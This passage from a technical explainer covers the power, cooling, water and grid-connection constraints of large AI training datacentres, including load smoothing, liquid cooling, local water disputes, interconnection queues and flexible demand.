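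The companies also haven't settled how to ground the system. Huntington and Tu compare four methods. One grounds the midpoint, which gives the plus and minus 400 volts used in Mt Diablo. Grounding one conductor instead puts the other at 800 volts.

Estimates of the savings vary. Miller reports a 5% improvement in power efficiency, while Patrizio gives 8–12% off annual energy costs and 50–80% less copper. An 8–12% energy saving is hard to reconcile with an efficient site. At a PUE of 1.08, cooling and power losses outside the IT equipment account for only 7.4% of the site's energy, so part of the saving would have to come from inside the racks. Outside the racks, most of the copper saving comes from using two wires instead of four, since each wire carries about the same current to deliver a megawatt at 480 volts AC as at 800 volts DC.

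### When thousands of chips pause together

Training runs thousands of chips in lockstep, which causes power swings that higher voltage does not reduce. In each step, the chips draw close to full power while they multiply matrices and much less while they wait for one another's results. In an ordinary data centre, thousands of unrelated jobs run at once, and their rises and falls in power use mostly cancel out.

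*Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports power swings of tens of megawatts in Google's clusters. The swings were almost instantaneous, came as often as every few seconds and could continue for weeks or months. Such swings wear out transformers, cables and generators, and can repeatedly trigger the UPS, which shortens its life. In one test, they also made the temperature of a chip's hottest spot fluctuate by about 20 °C. Repeated heating and cooling can warp the materials around a chip even if the chip never overheats.

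Outside the site, the frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size, because grids have natural frequencies at which small disturbances build up. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that most of the fluctuation measured in a large training job on H100 GPUs was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines resonate below one cycle per second, and neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5. A training run with one step per second, like the Llama 3 70B example, would fall within this range.

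The most alarming possibility is that power swings damage the shafts of power-station turbines, which resonate from about 7 cycles per second upwards. Those frequencies are above the main range Choukse and colleagues measured, but abrupt swings also contain weaker, faster components. In a square on-off pattern that repeats once a second, the component at 7 cycles per second is a seventh as strong as the main one. How much of that component reaches a turbine depends on the local grid.

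Utilities therefore set several kinds of limit, which differ from one utility to the next:

- how many megawatts per second a site's load may rise or fall
- how far it may fluctuate over short periods
- how much of the fluctuation may fall within a critical band, for example no more than 20% between 0.1 and 20 cycles per second

### Smoothing the load

Google uses the compiler, the software that turns a model's program into instructions for the TPU, to reduce the power swings. The compiler identifies the points where chips synchronise and spreads the work of the chip's main units more evenly around those points. In Gan and Ranganathan's test, this cut the power swings by nearly 50% and the temperature swings from about 20 °C to 10 °C. It reduced performance by less than 1% and slightly increased average power.

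That is cheap, but when a swing is tens of megawatts, half of it can still exceed a utility's limit. *Agile AI architectures*, by Ranganathan and Vahdat, reports that Google has also used batteries to counter the "spikiness" of training.

Microsoft's Firefly software uses a cruder method for GPUs. It monitors each GPU and runs pointless matrix multiplications whenever activity drops. It can hold a GPU at its full rated power, but has to pause regularly to check whether the real work has resumed. These checks and the filler work slow training by up to 5%, and a crash in the filler program can also crash the training job. A cloud company needs its customer's cooperation to run such software, whereas Google controls the chip, the compiler and many of the jobs.

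Nvidia's GB200 chips can do the smoothing in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level and a maximum rate of change, and the chip burns extra power when its workload would otherwise draw less than the minimum. In a simulation based on the measured job, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. This raises the electricity bill and the cooling load but not the peak power, so the site can still power the same number of chips.

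Even this may not satisfy a strict utility. The minimum can't go above 90% of rated power, and brief peaks still reach 110%, so the draw can still vary by 20% of rated power. If a utility allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, the chip's controls alone can't keep it within that limit.

Energy storage wastes much less, because it charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute. Choukse and colleagues favour putting it in the racks, where the power is already DC and the storage also protects the equipment upstream. They tested this only in simulation.

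| Remedy | Effect on the swings | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google's compiler | Nearly halves them | Under 1% of performance |
| Firefly | Can hold GPUs at full power | Up to 5% of performance, wasted energy |
| GB200 power floor at 90% | Limits them to about 20% of rated power | 10.5% more energy |
| Storage in the racks | Evens out repeating swings | Extra hardware and space |

How much storage a site needs depends on how long each change lasts. Suppose a 100-megawatt job alternates between full and half power once a second. To even this out, storage has to supply or absorb 25 megawatts for half a second at a time, which takes 3.5 kilowatt-hours. But if the job stops and the utility wants the load to fall steadily to zero over five minutes, the storage has to absorb about 4,200 kilowatt-hours, roughly 1,200 times as much.

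Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using storage for the constant swings and having the chips burn extra power during the rare starts and stops, because batteries large enough to cover those would sit idle most of the time. Each 18.3-kilowatt supply in Nvidia's power rack stores 1,200 joules to smooth the constant swings. If all of that is usable, it can even out swings between full and half power that repeat about twice a second or faster. Slower swings need more storage or help from the chips.

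Choukse and colleagues also ask developers for less synchronous training methods. Decoupled DiLoCo should help here too, because its groups of chips would pause at different times.

### Fitting more chips on the same supply

Synchronised loads also undermine oversubscription, the practice of installing more equipment than the power supply could support at full load. Oversubscription works in ordinary data centres because their servers rarely reach peak power at the same time.

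For example, suppose each server can draw 1,000 watts but averages 600, with a standard deviation of 200. A 10-megawatt supply can run 10,000 of these servers at full power. If their loads vary independently, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of servers. For 16,400 servers, the total averages 9.84 megawatts with a standard deviation of about 0.026, so it almost never reaches 10. Real loads are less independent because users are awake at the same hours, so operators have to leave a larger margin.

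In a training run, all the chips can reach full power at once. Gan and Ranganathan write that the peak can approach the rated power of all the equipment, which leaves little room to oversubscribe the power supply. Serving a trained model leaves more room, because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

Operators who oversubscribe need power capping as a safeguard. When total power draw approaches the limit, the system slows some chips before a breaker trips. In synchronous training, slowing a few chips delays all the others, so it makes more sense to cap every chip equally.

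A permanent cap of this kind can increase a site's total computation. Lowering a chip's clock speed also allows a lower voltage, so in the simplest model power falls with the cube of the speed. A chip limited to 90% of its power would run at about 96.5% of its speed, and the same supply could feed 11% more chips, for a total gain of about 7%. The real gain would be smaller because memory and network equipment don't follow the cube rule. Buying extra chips and running them slowly also makes sense only where power is scarcer than chips.

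### Buildings that outlast their first chips

A power system designed for one kind of rack may not suit the next. Google has introduced a new TPU generation every year since 2023, but planning and building a data centre often takes more than a year. A hall laid out for an Ironwood pod of 144 racks would have to be rearranged for a TPU 8t pod, which fills 300.

Ranganathan and Vahdat argue that data centres should therefore be "fungible", or able to take different hardware. They want companies to build power, cooling and server halls as separate modules with standard connections, and to "late-bind", or choose equipment as late as possible. One reason they give is that demand is hard to predict. Google's use of AI accelerators grew 15-fold in 24 months, and a company that commits to a layout years ahead is likely to guess wrong. Google also wants to use other companies' buildings, which is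 easier if their connections and layouts are standard.

The electrical difficulty is mostly in the last few metres of the power path. The same substation can feed a 100-megawatt hall of 1,000 racks at 100 kilowatts each or 100 racks at a megawatt each, but the two layouts need different busways, cables and floors. Bojja notes that new racks draw 5 to 10 times the power that existing data centres were built for, and are so heavy that they probably need concrete floors instead of raised ones.

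Sidecar racks limit the changes to a single row. Nvidia advertises its power rack as needing no changes to a building's electrical system. But Huntington and Tu point out in the white paper that the rack takes up floor space and needs 12 to 24 heavy AC cables, and that operators may have to check whether the row's existing supply can carry the load.

The alternative is to oversize the wiring from the start. For new halls, Huntington and Tu propose busways rated at 1,250 amperes, enough for a megawatt at 800 volts, even though current racks need about a third of that. The owner pays for the extra capacity immediately and gets nothing for it if later racks are less dense than expected or use a different voltage. Common standards reduce this risk by giving equipment makers a reason to keep using the same connections.

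In October 2026, Google, Meta, AMD and Nvidia published version 0.7 of the Open Data Center Specification, a shared building specification for power, cooling and physical layout (Mitchell, *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*, 2026). *AI巨擘聯手制定資料中心建物OCP標準 引領電源與散熱鏈卡位2027年新商機* (DIGITIMES, 2026) attributes the move to rising rack power and the difficulty of refitting existing buildings. The specification includes cooling because nearly all the power a rack draws turns into heat, so a hall wired for megawatt racks also needs pipes that can carry away a megawatt of heat from each one.

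## Removing the heat and the water it takes

Since nearly all of a rack's power becomes heat, the flow of coolant it needs follows from one formula:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram of a substance by one degree, about 4,190 joules for water. If a one-megawatt rack warms its cooling water by 10 °C, it needs:

1,000,000 ÷ (4,190 × 10) ≈ 24 kilograms, or 24 litres, per second

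A kilogram of air absorbs only about 1,005 joules per degree and fills 0.83 cubic metres, so the same rack would need 83 cubic metres of air per second. To pass through a rack front 0.6 metres wide and 2.2 metres high, that air would have to move at 63 metres per second, nearly twice the minimum wind speed of a hurricane. At 100 kilowatts, roughly an Ironwood rack at full load, the air would still have to move at about 6 metres per second. Fans can move air that fast, but their power use rises with the cube of their speed.

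### From the chip to the outside air

*Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025) describes how heat leaves a TPU. A cold plate, a copper block with very narrow channels, presses against each chip, and water in the channels picks up the heat. Pipes in the rack, called manifolds, supply the cold plates and collect the warmed water. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps this water round a closed loop and passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger. The water in the two loops never mixes, so engineers can keep the rack loop clean and at a steady pressure.

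Cold plates don't cover every component. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that air still cools about 20% or more of the load in liquid-cooled AI racks.

The facility loop then carries the heat outdoors, where operators can remove it in three main ways. A cooling tower evaporates water, which can cool the loop below the temperature of the surrounding air. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. It uses no water, but it can't cool the loop below the outdoor temperature. A chiller refrigerates the loop in any weather, but its compressor needs a lot of electricity and it still has to pass the heat to a tower or a dry cooler. SemiAnalysis attributes 60–80% of a data centre's overhead power to cooling, mainly to chillers, so operators save the most power by rarely running the chillers.

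Companies often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, which describes the water that circulates through the racks and says nothing about how the heat leaves the building. Han and colleagues give the example of a site with closed-loop cooling that has reserved 8 million gallons a day for evaporation in the hottest weather. (A US gallon is 3.8 litres.)

### Leaks, clogs and stopped pumps

Leaks tend to start at joints and hose couplings. Particles, corrosion and microbial growth can clog the narrow channels and leave a chip without enough water. Google's engineers test the joints before the computing hardware arrives, filter the water, and monitor it for corrosion and growth.

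To guard against pump failures, each Google coolant distribution unit has six modules with their own pumps and heat exchangers, and any five can carry the full load. Technicians can disconnect one for repair while the others run. If each module works 99.9% of the time and fails independently, five modules without a spare would all be working 99.5% of the time, while at least five out of six would be working 99.9985% of the time.

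A spare module doesn't help if a shared pipe leaks or the whole unit loses power. The CDU also has battery backup for power failures, because the loop can't absorb heat for long without its pumps. If a 100-kilowatt rack and its pipes held 50 litres of water, that water would warm by about 1 °C every two seconds once the pumps stopped.

Padilla and Iyengar report that Google's liquid-cooled fleet has had 99.999% uptime since 2020, or about five minutes of downtime a year, but they don't specify which outages count. If the figure applies to each rack, the 14,400 racks in a hundred Ironwood pods would lose about 3.5 rack-hours a day in total. That is small compared with the host failures in the earlier example, which came every 7.8 minutes, and it is consistent with Meta's finding that cooling caused 0.3% of the interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job.

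### How TPUs moved to water

Google's engineers began experimenting with liquid cooling in 2014 and first used it for TPUs with the third generation, in 2018. The v3 pod had 128 chips per rack, up from 64 in the air-cooled v2 pod, although each v3 chip ran at a 30% higher frequency and had a power limit 1.6 times as high. The cooling pumps used less than 5% of the power that fans would have needed to do the same job.

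In TPU v3, water flowed through the cold plates one after another, so the last chip received water that the others had already warmed. TPU v4 supplied water to its chips in parallel, with a valve that adjusted the flow, and its cold plates touched the bare silicon instead of a lid. By the end of 2024, Google had more than a gigawatt of liquid-cooled capacity.

The eighth-generation TPUs use Google's fourth-generation liquid cooling, which Vahdat says sustains densities that air cooling cannot. Google's earlier liquid cooling did this too, and Vahdat gives no figures for flow or temperature. In August 2025, Padilla and Iyengar wrote that Google was already installing the fourth-generation coolant distribution unit (CDU) and that its design drew on past experience, so it is probably a refinement of the older units.

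The fifth generation, Project Deschutes, is a larger step because Google designed it for one-megawatt racks. Boyd (2025), one of its manufacturers, rates the unit at 2 megawatts, with rack water only 3 °C warmer than the building's water. It also supplies 80 pounds per square inch of pressure, which helps push water through fine channels. According to *nVent Google Project Deschutes 5.0 CDU, CX121 liquid cooling* (2026), another manufacturer's version pumps 500 gallons a minute, or about 32 litres per second. The formula above gives a water temperature rise of 15 °C at full load. Eight units could cool an Ironwood pod even if all 144 racks drew 100 kilowatts each.

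Kabbani (2025), a Google engineer, explains that Deschutes can sit in a row of racks or away from it, and can use water or a 25% propylene glycol mixture. Google published the specification so its own sites and other companies' buildings could use the same equipment. Ranganathan and Vahdat name seven suppliers that have shown versions of Deschutes.

Older halls are harder to adapt for liquid cooling. For buildings with ordinary air handling, Google Cloud offers Brazos, a set of in-rack cooling units that lets operators install liquid-cooled machines. Brazos handles 60 kilowatts per rack, well below the full load of an Ironwood rack.

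### Trading water for electricity

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, or 0.67 kilowatt-hours. A cooling tower that removed all the heat by evaporation would therefore consume about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of computing. For a gigawatt of chips, that comes to 36 million litres, or 9.5 million gallons, a day.

A cooling tower's water use depends partly on the weather. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) simulated liquid-cooled data centres in 57 cities and found that evaporative systems used between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour. In cool weather, a tower sheds part of the heat by warming the air instead of evaporating water. In hot, dry places it relies more on evaporation, and a chiller adds heat that the tower must also remove.

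Google consumes an average of about 1.0 litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, an estimate based on company-wide totals that include offices. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists 10,869 million gallons of water consumed and 44 terawatt-hours of energy used in 2025 by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a PUE (total site energy divided by computing energy) of 1.09 for its data centres, compared with an industry average of 1.54. Dividing Alphabet's energy use by 1.09 gives the approximate computing energy. At 1.0 litre per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of chips would consume about 6.3 million gallons of water a day, or 630 million gallons over a 100-day training run.

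A low PUE doesn't always require much water. Han and colleagues compared large operators' US data centres in 2024, without naming the companies. One had a PUE of 1.09 and consumed 1.13 litres per kilowatt-hour, while another had a PUE of 1.08 and consumed 0.14. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper funded by Amazon's cloud division, found that Amazon and Meta used the least water per kilowatt-hour. The paper attributes this to companies being able to design servers and buildings together when they control both, but Google also controls both. Climate and the age of the buildings probably explain part of the gap.

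Estimates of the electricity saved by cooling with water differ because some cover a whole year and others only the hottest hours. Google puts the saving at roughly 10% of a data centre's energy in many places. Han and colleagues cite another company's estimate of 25–35% for its Louisiana sites at the summer peak.

The summer peak matters most for computing capacity because a site must stay within its grid connection at every hour. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) cites a company's figures for Central Europe, where evaporative cooling lowers the peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10. At the lower PUE, a one-gigawatt connection leaves 909 megawatts for computing instead of 741, a difference that would power about 17 Ironwood pods.

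### Letting the water run warmer

Operators can avoid part of this trade-off by supplying the racks with water warmer than today's typical 30 °C, because water that is warm enough can release its heat to the outside air without a chiller. Zhang and colleagues found that evaporative systems could work without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone with supply water at 33 °C. Dry systems needed 49 °C to do the same. At 45 °C, which Nvidia says its Rubin chips can accept, dry systems could work without chillers for that much of the year on 77% of the world's land area.

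In one set of simulations, dry cooling had a lower annual PUE than evaporative cooling in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature, partly because the simulated towers ran their spray pumps continuously. Annual PUE also doesn't show performance on hot afternoons, when evaporation helps most.

Warmer water raises the computing equipment's own power use, because hotter chips leak more current, and PUE does not capture this increase. Zhang and colleagues found that evaporative systems with current GPUs used the least total energy at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco, well below the temperatures that minimise PUE. Padilla and Iyengar expect future AI chips to need colder coolant, because their heat is more concentrated and takes a less direct path out of the chip. Nvidia's 45 °C figure suggests that better cold plates can offset this, but the two companies'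 expectations differ.

Hybrid systems run dry in cool weather and evaporate water only when needed. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a 24-month trial at a US government laboratory in which a hybrid system cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour without using more energy. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues show that performance depends heavily on when the spraying starts.

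| Outdoor temperature at which spraying starts | Median water use (litres per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.21 |
| 10 °C | 0.82 |
| 20 °C | 0.37 |
| 30 °C | 0.03 |

Starting to spray at 30 °C instead of 1 °C saves about 98% of the water over a year. But the system still sprays on a 35 °C day, so the local utility needs pipes and treatment plants large enough to meet that day's demand. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of computing with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water capacity a day, and more in hot climates. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average US water system had only 0.72 million gallons a day to spare.

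### Disputes over local water

National totals are a poor measure of these conflicts. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts direct consumption by US data centres at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and Google points out that this is less than 1% of what Americans use on their lawns. But the Water Foundation reports that two thirds of new data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress.

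The Google site that uses the most water is in Council Bluffs, Iowa. It withdrew 1.746 billion gallons in 2025, according to Cardinal News (2026). Flatwater Free Press reports that it consumed 1.3 billion of those gallons and returned the rest to the local supply. The National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources* (2026) notes that the water comes from the Missouri, a very large river.

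The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people in Oregon, has a much smaller supply. Google's data centres there consumed about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's total, according to Latitude Media. In 2012, their share was 12%. The city gets most of its water from the Dog River, a small mountain stream, and its reservoir holds 900 acre-feet, or about 290 million gallons.

In *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*, Ehrlich (2026) reported for Oregon Public Broadcasting that The Dalles plans to more than triple its reservoir's capacity. The city is asking Congress for the national forest land around the reservoir, which would avoid a federal environmental review. Environmental groups fear that larger withdrawals would harm threatened salmon and steelhead downstream, and they name Google as the main source of new demand. The mayor replied that Google "is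 really not a factor in this at all" and that the city would have expanded the reservoir anyway.

That is hard to reconcile with the city's own 2024 water plan, which projects that one unnamed industrial user will need at least a million gallons a day, the amount Google was using at the time. The city had added only about 1,700 residents in 15 years. City officials criticised OPB's reporting, and OPB stood by it in Ehrlich's *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (2026).

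Google denies being behind the land transfer. Google (2026) stresses that it has given the city $28 million of water works, including a system that stores surplus water underground for dry summers, and rights to more than 100 million gallons of groundwater a year. Ehrlich reports that those rights allow the city to pump up to 3.88 million gallons a day, which would be 1.4 billion a year if it used them fully. Google received large tax reductions and a guaranteed water supply in return for its investment.

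Google has a contract for up to 2 million gallons of water a day in Botetourt County, Virginia, and may later want 8 million. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure strategy and sustainability, told Latitude Media that people who treat such a maximum as everyday use commit a "peak capacity fallacy". That is a fair objection to estimating annual use by multiplying 2 million gallons by 365. But a utility has to reserve the capacity even if Google rarely uses it, and according to county records quoted by Han and colleagues, going to 8 million would limit the supply for other development and require new sources. Cardinal News notes that with the first 2 million, the region would still use less water than it did 20 years ago.

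*The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that the data centre's developer is suing a utility district in the hope of combining the water rights of several plots of farmland.

Google says it now studies the local watershed before choosing a cooling design, and uses air cooling or recycled water where the risk is high. Its site in Horndal, Sweden, will use air cooling after residents worried about a nearby lake, according to PPC Land. Google publishes each site's annual water use and has committed more than $500 million to water systems near its data centres.

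Google has promised more broadly to replenish more water than it consumes by 2030. Its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) puts the amount replenished in 2025 at 7.7 billion gallons, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. The projects include wetland restoration and leak repairs. Restoring a wetland in another river basin adds no water to the Dog River in August, so the global percentage is a poor guide to the effect on any one town.

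### Where cooling sets a limit

There is no published evidence that cooling limits the size of a training run. Operators can add cooling units as they add racks, and cooling failures interrupt training far less often than chip and server faults do. Cooling does limit how many chips fit in a rack, but this matters less for Google than for Nvidia because Google can spread a pod over more racks.

Water shortages limit where companies can build with evaporative cooling, but companies can usually choose a dry system instead. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites a switch to dry cooling in California that raised total costs by only 0.7%. The larger drawback is that on hot days, dry cooling takes power that the chips could have used.

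An operator could install enough chips to use the full power supply in cool weather and slow them down in the heat. In the Central European example, the power for computing would fall by 18% in the worst hours, from 909 to 741 megawatts. By the cube rule from the previous section, the chips would lose about 7% of their speed, or somewhat more in practice. Ren and colleagues prefer to combine some evaporation with batteries and modest slowdowns, since hot periods can last 5 to 12 hours a day for several months. An operator who wants full speed all summer without using water needs a larger power supply, which in the Central European example is 1.35 gigawatts for each gigawatt of computing instead of 1.1.

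## Securing gigawatts of electricity

Data centre developers often ask for a gigawatt of power within about two years, and the US grid can rarely supply it that soon. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a median of five years from grid connection request to commercial operation for US power plants that opened in 2025. Data centres go through a separate process because they draw power instead of supplying it, and *Large Load Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years in some regions.

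### Why a connection takes years

When a developer requests power, the utility's engineers simulate the network with the new site added. They test the most demanding hours of the year with a major line or power plant out of service, and look for wires that would overload and places where the voltage would sag. Then they design upgrades to fix these problems. The upgrades needed depend on which earlier requests go ahead, so if one is withdrawn, the engineers may have to redo the studies for projects behind it in the queue.

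Many requests for grid connections are speculative, because developers apply in several places and build in one. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. Its pending requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

The grid also has to meet demand in the highest hour of the year. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its load reached a record 168,158 megawatts on 2 July 2026, according to Advanced Energy United, an industry association. On the morning of 22 July, the load was about 100,000 megawatts, or 59% of the record. A gigawatt data centre that runs day and night adds a full gigawatt to the peak, so it needs new capacity even though many plants and lines have spare capacity for most of the year.

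New transmission lines are the slowest part. In February 2026 PJM's board approved an underground line to bring 3,000 megawatts to Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's densest cluster of data centres. EUCI, a training company for the power industry, gives June 2032 as the line's completion date. Substations also need large transformers, and the research company Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks in 2025.

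Published waiting times are hard to compare because some cover only the studies and others the whole process.

- **Northern Virginia:** Dominion, the local utility, told developers in 2024 that the largest sites could wait up to seven years for power.
- **PJM as a whole:** PJM (2026) puts the studies alone at two years and has proposed to cut them to one.
- **Central plains:** The Southwest Power Pool offers some large sites a 90-day study, which does not include construction.
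- **Texas:** The grid operator, ERCOT, had taken 22.9 gigawatts of large loads through its planning studies by February 2026, and 5.7 gigawatts of that was operating, according to slides published by NERC (2026), the body that writes North American grid reliability standards.
- **Ireland:** Data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin until 2028. Rules from December 2025 let developers connect if they bring generation or batteries that can match their own demand.

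### Ways round the wait

Developers who can't wait have several ways to get power sooner. The table gives rough figures from 2024 to 2026. Costs per kilowatt are for building a plant, and costs per megawatt-hour are for the electricity it produces.

| Route | Time to first power | Cost | Scale | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines and small turbines | Months to about two years | About $2,000 per kilowatt | A few megawatts per machine | Air pollution, fuel supply |
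| Large gas turbines | 2029 or later for many orders | $2,000–2,500 per kilowatt | Hundreds of megawatts each | Manufacturers' backlogs |
| Batteries | One to two years | About $200 per kilowatt-hour stored | Up to a gigawatt for a few hours | Produce no energy |
| Solar, batteries and backup gas | About two years | $93–109 per megawatt-hour | Limited by land | Large sites, mostly in sunny regions |
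| Restarted nuclear plants | Three to four years | Over $100 per megawatt-hour | 600–850 megawatts | Very few suitable plants |
| New small reactors | 2030s | Unproven | 50–500 megawatts | No commercial US plant yet |

*Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* (2024), a study by Baranko and colleagues, estimates that a data centre with no grid connection would pay $93 per megawatt-hour if it got 44% of its energy from solar, compared with $86 if it ran entirely on large gas turbines. At 90% solar, the cost would rise to $109. That premium is small for a company whose chips cost far more than their electricity, but the land is harder to find. Panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a steady gigawatt takes 4 gigawatts of panels, which cover roughly 100 square kilometres. Adding wind power reduces the storage needed, since wind also blows at night.

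Contracts with existing nuclear plants are quick to arrange. Amazon has one for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. But that power used to serve other customers, who now need power from elsewhere. Restarting a closed plant adds supply. Google has agreed to buy most of the output of Duane Arnold, a 615-megawatt reactor in Iowa that its owner plans to reopen in early 2029. Google has also ordered 500 megawatts of small reactors from Kairos Power, for delivery by 2035.

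A company that builds its own plant may still have to wait in a queue if it wants to sell power to the grid. Oklo, a reactor developer, told regulators that missing one PJM study cycle would delay its 750-megawatt project in Virginia by at least 18 months (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has reduced this problem for plants beside data centres by ordering PJM to study only the power they will export. If a 1,000-megawatt plant supplies 900 megawatts on site, PJM need only study the other 100, according to Mondaq.

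In December 2025, Alphabet agreed to pay $4.75 billion, plus debt, for Intersect, which develops data centres and power plants side by side and already had projects under way. Intersect expected to have 10.8 gigawatts operating or in development by 2028. The price works out at $440 per kilowatt of that capacity, far too little for finished plants, so Alphabet was mainly paying for land, permits, grid positions and staff. It still has to pay for most of the construction.

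Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would also put TPUs in orbit, on solar-powered satellites linked by laser. The satellites would be in almost constant sunlight, where a panel can produce up to eight times as much energy as on the ground. Google and the satellite company Planet intend to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Google estimates that launch costs would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s, so the project can't relieve this decade's electricity shortage.

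### Anthropic's gas generators

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in September 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays the account from the Financial Times, which relied on one person for the size of the deal and called it the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company. A Texas supplier, OnePWR Solutions, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier and needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but instead took over the orders and the installation work, which in effect gave it a place near the front of Caterpillar's queue.

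The price is $2,000 per kilowatt. An off-grid site needs spare machines for breakdowns and maintenance. If a fifth of them stand by, 1.36 gigawatts remain, which at Google's PUE of 1.09 would run about 125 Ironwood pods. The electricity would cost:

- generators: $3.4 billion spread over ten years at 80% output, or 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour
- fuel: 8,500 British thermal units per kilowatt-hour at $4 per million, or 3.4 cents

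The total of 6.3 cents leaves out interest, maintenance and the gas pipeline. It is a competitive price for industrial power, and the purchase is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars such a site would spend on chips. An owner of idle chips would probably pay much more for power to start a year earlier.

Nobody has reported where the generators will go, so it isn't known whether the site has a gas supply or permits. Local opposition is a risk, since xAI faces a lawsuit over the gas turbines at its Memphis site. Anthropic could also use the generators until a grid connection arrives, then keep them as backup.

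### Cutting demand in the worst hours

The grid has spare capacity for most of the year, so a data centre that cuts its load in the few hours of highest demand needs less new equipment. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much flexible load the existing US system could take. They used hourly demand records from 22 grid areas covering about 95% of the country's peak load. For each area, they added a constant new load and cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded the area's past seasonal peak. They then raised the new load until these cuts reached a set share of its yearly energy.

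| Share of yearly energy given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

In the first row, a data centre gives up the equivalent of 22 hours at full power. Even if all 22 hours fell within one 100-day training run, they would lengthen it by less than 1%. Gemini 2.5's training lost about 7% of its time to hardware failures and other interruptions. A developer that could connect a year earlier by accepting such cuts in power would gain far more computing than it lost.

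In 2024 Google reduced its machine-learning load during three grid events for the Omaha Public Power District, and in August 2025 it signed contracts with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to do the same on request. A training run can save a checkpoint and pause, and some other work can move to a different site. Google cautions that services such as Search and Maps are less flexible, so the share of a site's load that can be reduced or moved depends on how much of it is training.

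The Duke figures are an upper estimate, because Norris and colleagues did not model the transmission network. A region can have plenty of idle plants in April and still have no line that can carry another gigawatt to a particular town. Plants and lines also need maintenance, which their owners schedule for spring and autumn. PJM (2026) warned that the near-constant demand of data centres makes those seasons harder to manage. Spare capacity used by one customer is also unavailable to others, and in PJM, which was already short of its reserve target, other customers' peaks are growing too.

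Grid operators' authority to impose flexibility is also disputed. PJM proposed to let new data centres connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to be cut off first in a shortage (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Voluntary contracts avoid that objection. In an opinion piece, the electrical engineer Savalia predicts that developers who arrive ready to cut their load will get power first (*What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, 2026).

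Many sites would meet such a request by starting their backup generators, usually diesel, while the chips keep running. PJM treats this as an emergency measure. On 2 July 2026 it warned large customers in parts of Maryland, Virginia and Washington that they might have to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body, reports that PJM never gave the order.

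### When data centres disconnect together

A planned switch to backup power helps the grid, but a sudden one by many sites at once can destabilise it. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia out of service. Protection equipment isolated the fault as designed, but the voltage dipped briefly, and PJM reports that data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to their own generators. The loss of that load raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the output of nearly four large nuclear reactors.

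Power plants then produced more than customers were using, which pushed the grid's frequency above its normal 60 cycles per second. Operators cut generation and restored the balance in nine minutes, well within the 30 allowed. Nobody lost power, but the event was two and a half times as large as similar ones in July 2024 and February 2025, which were about 1,500 megawatts each.

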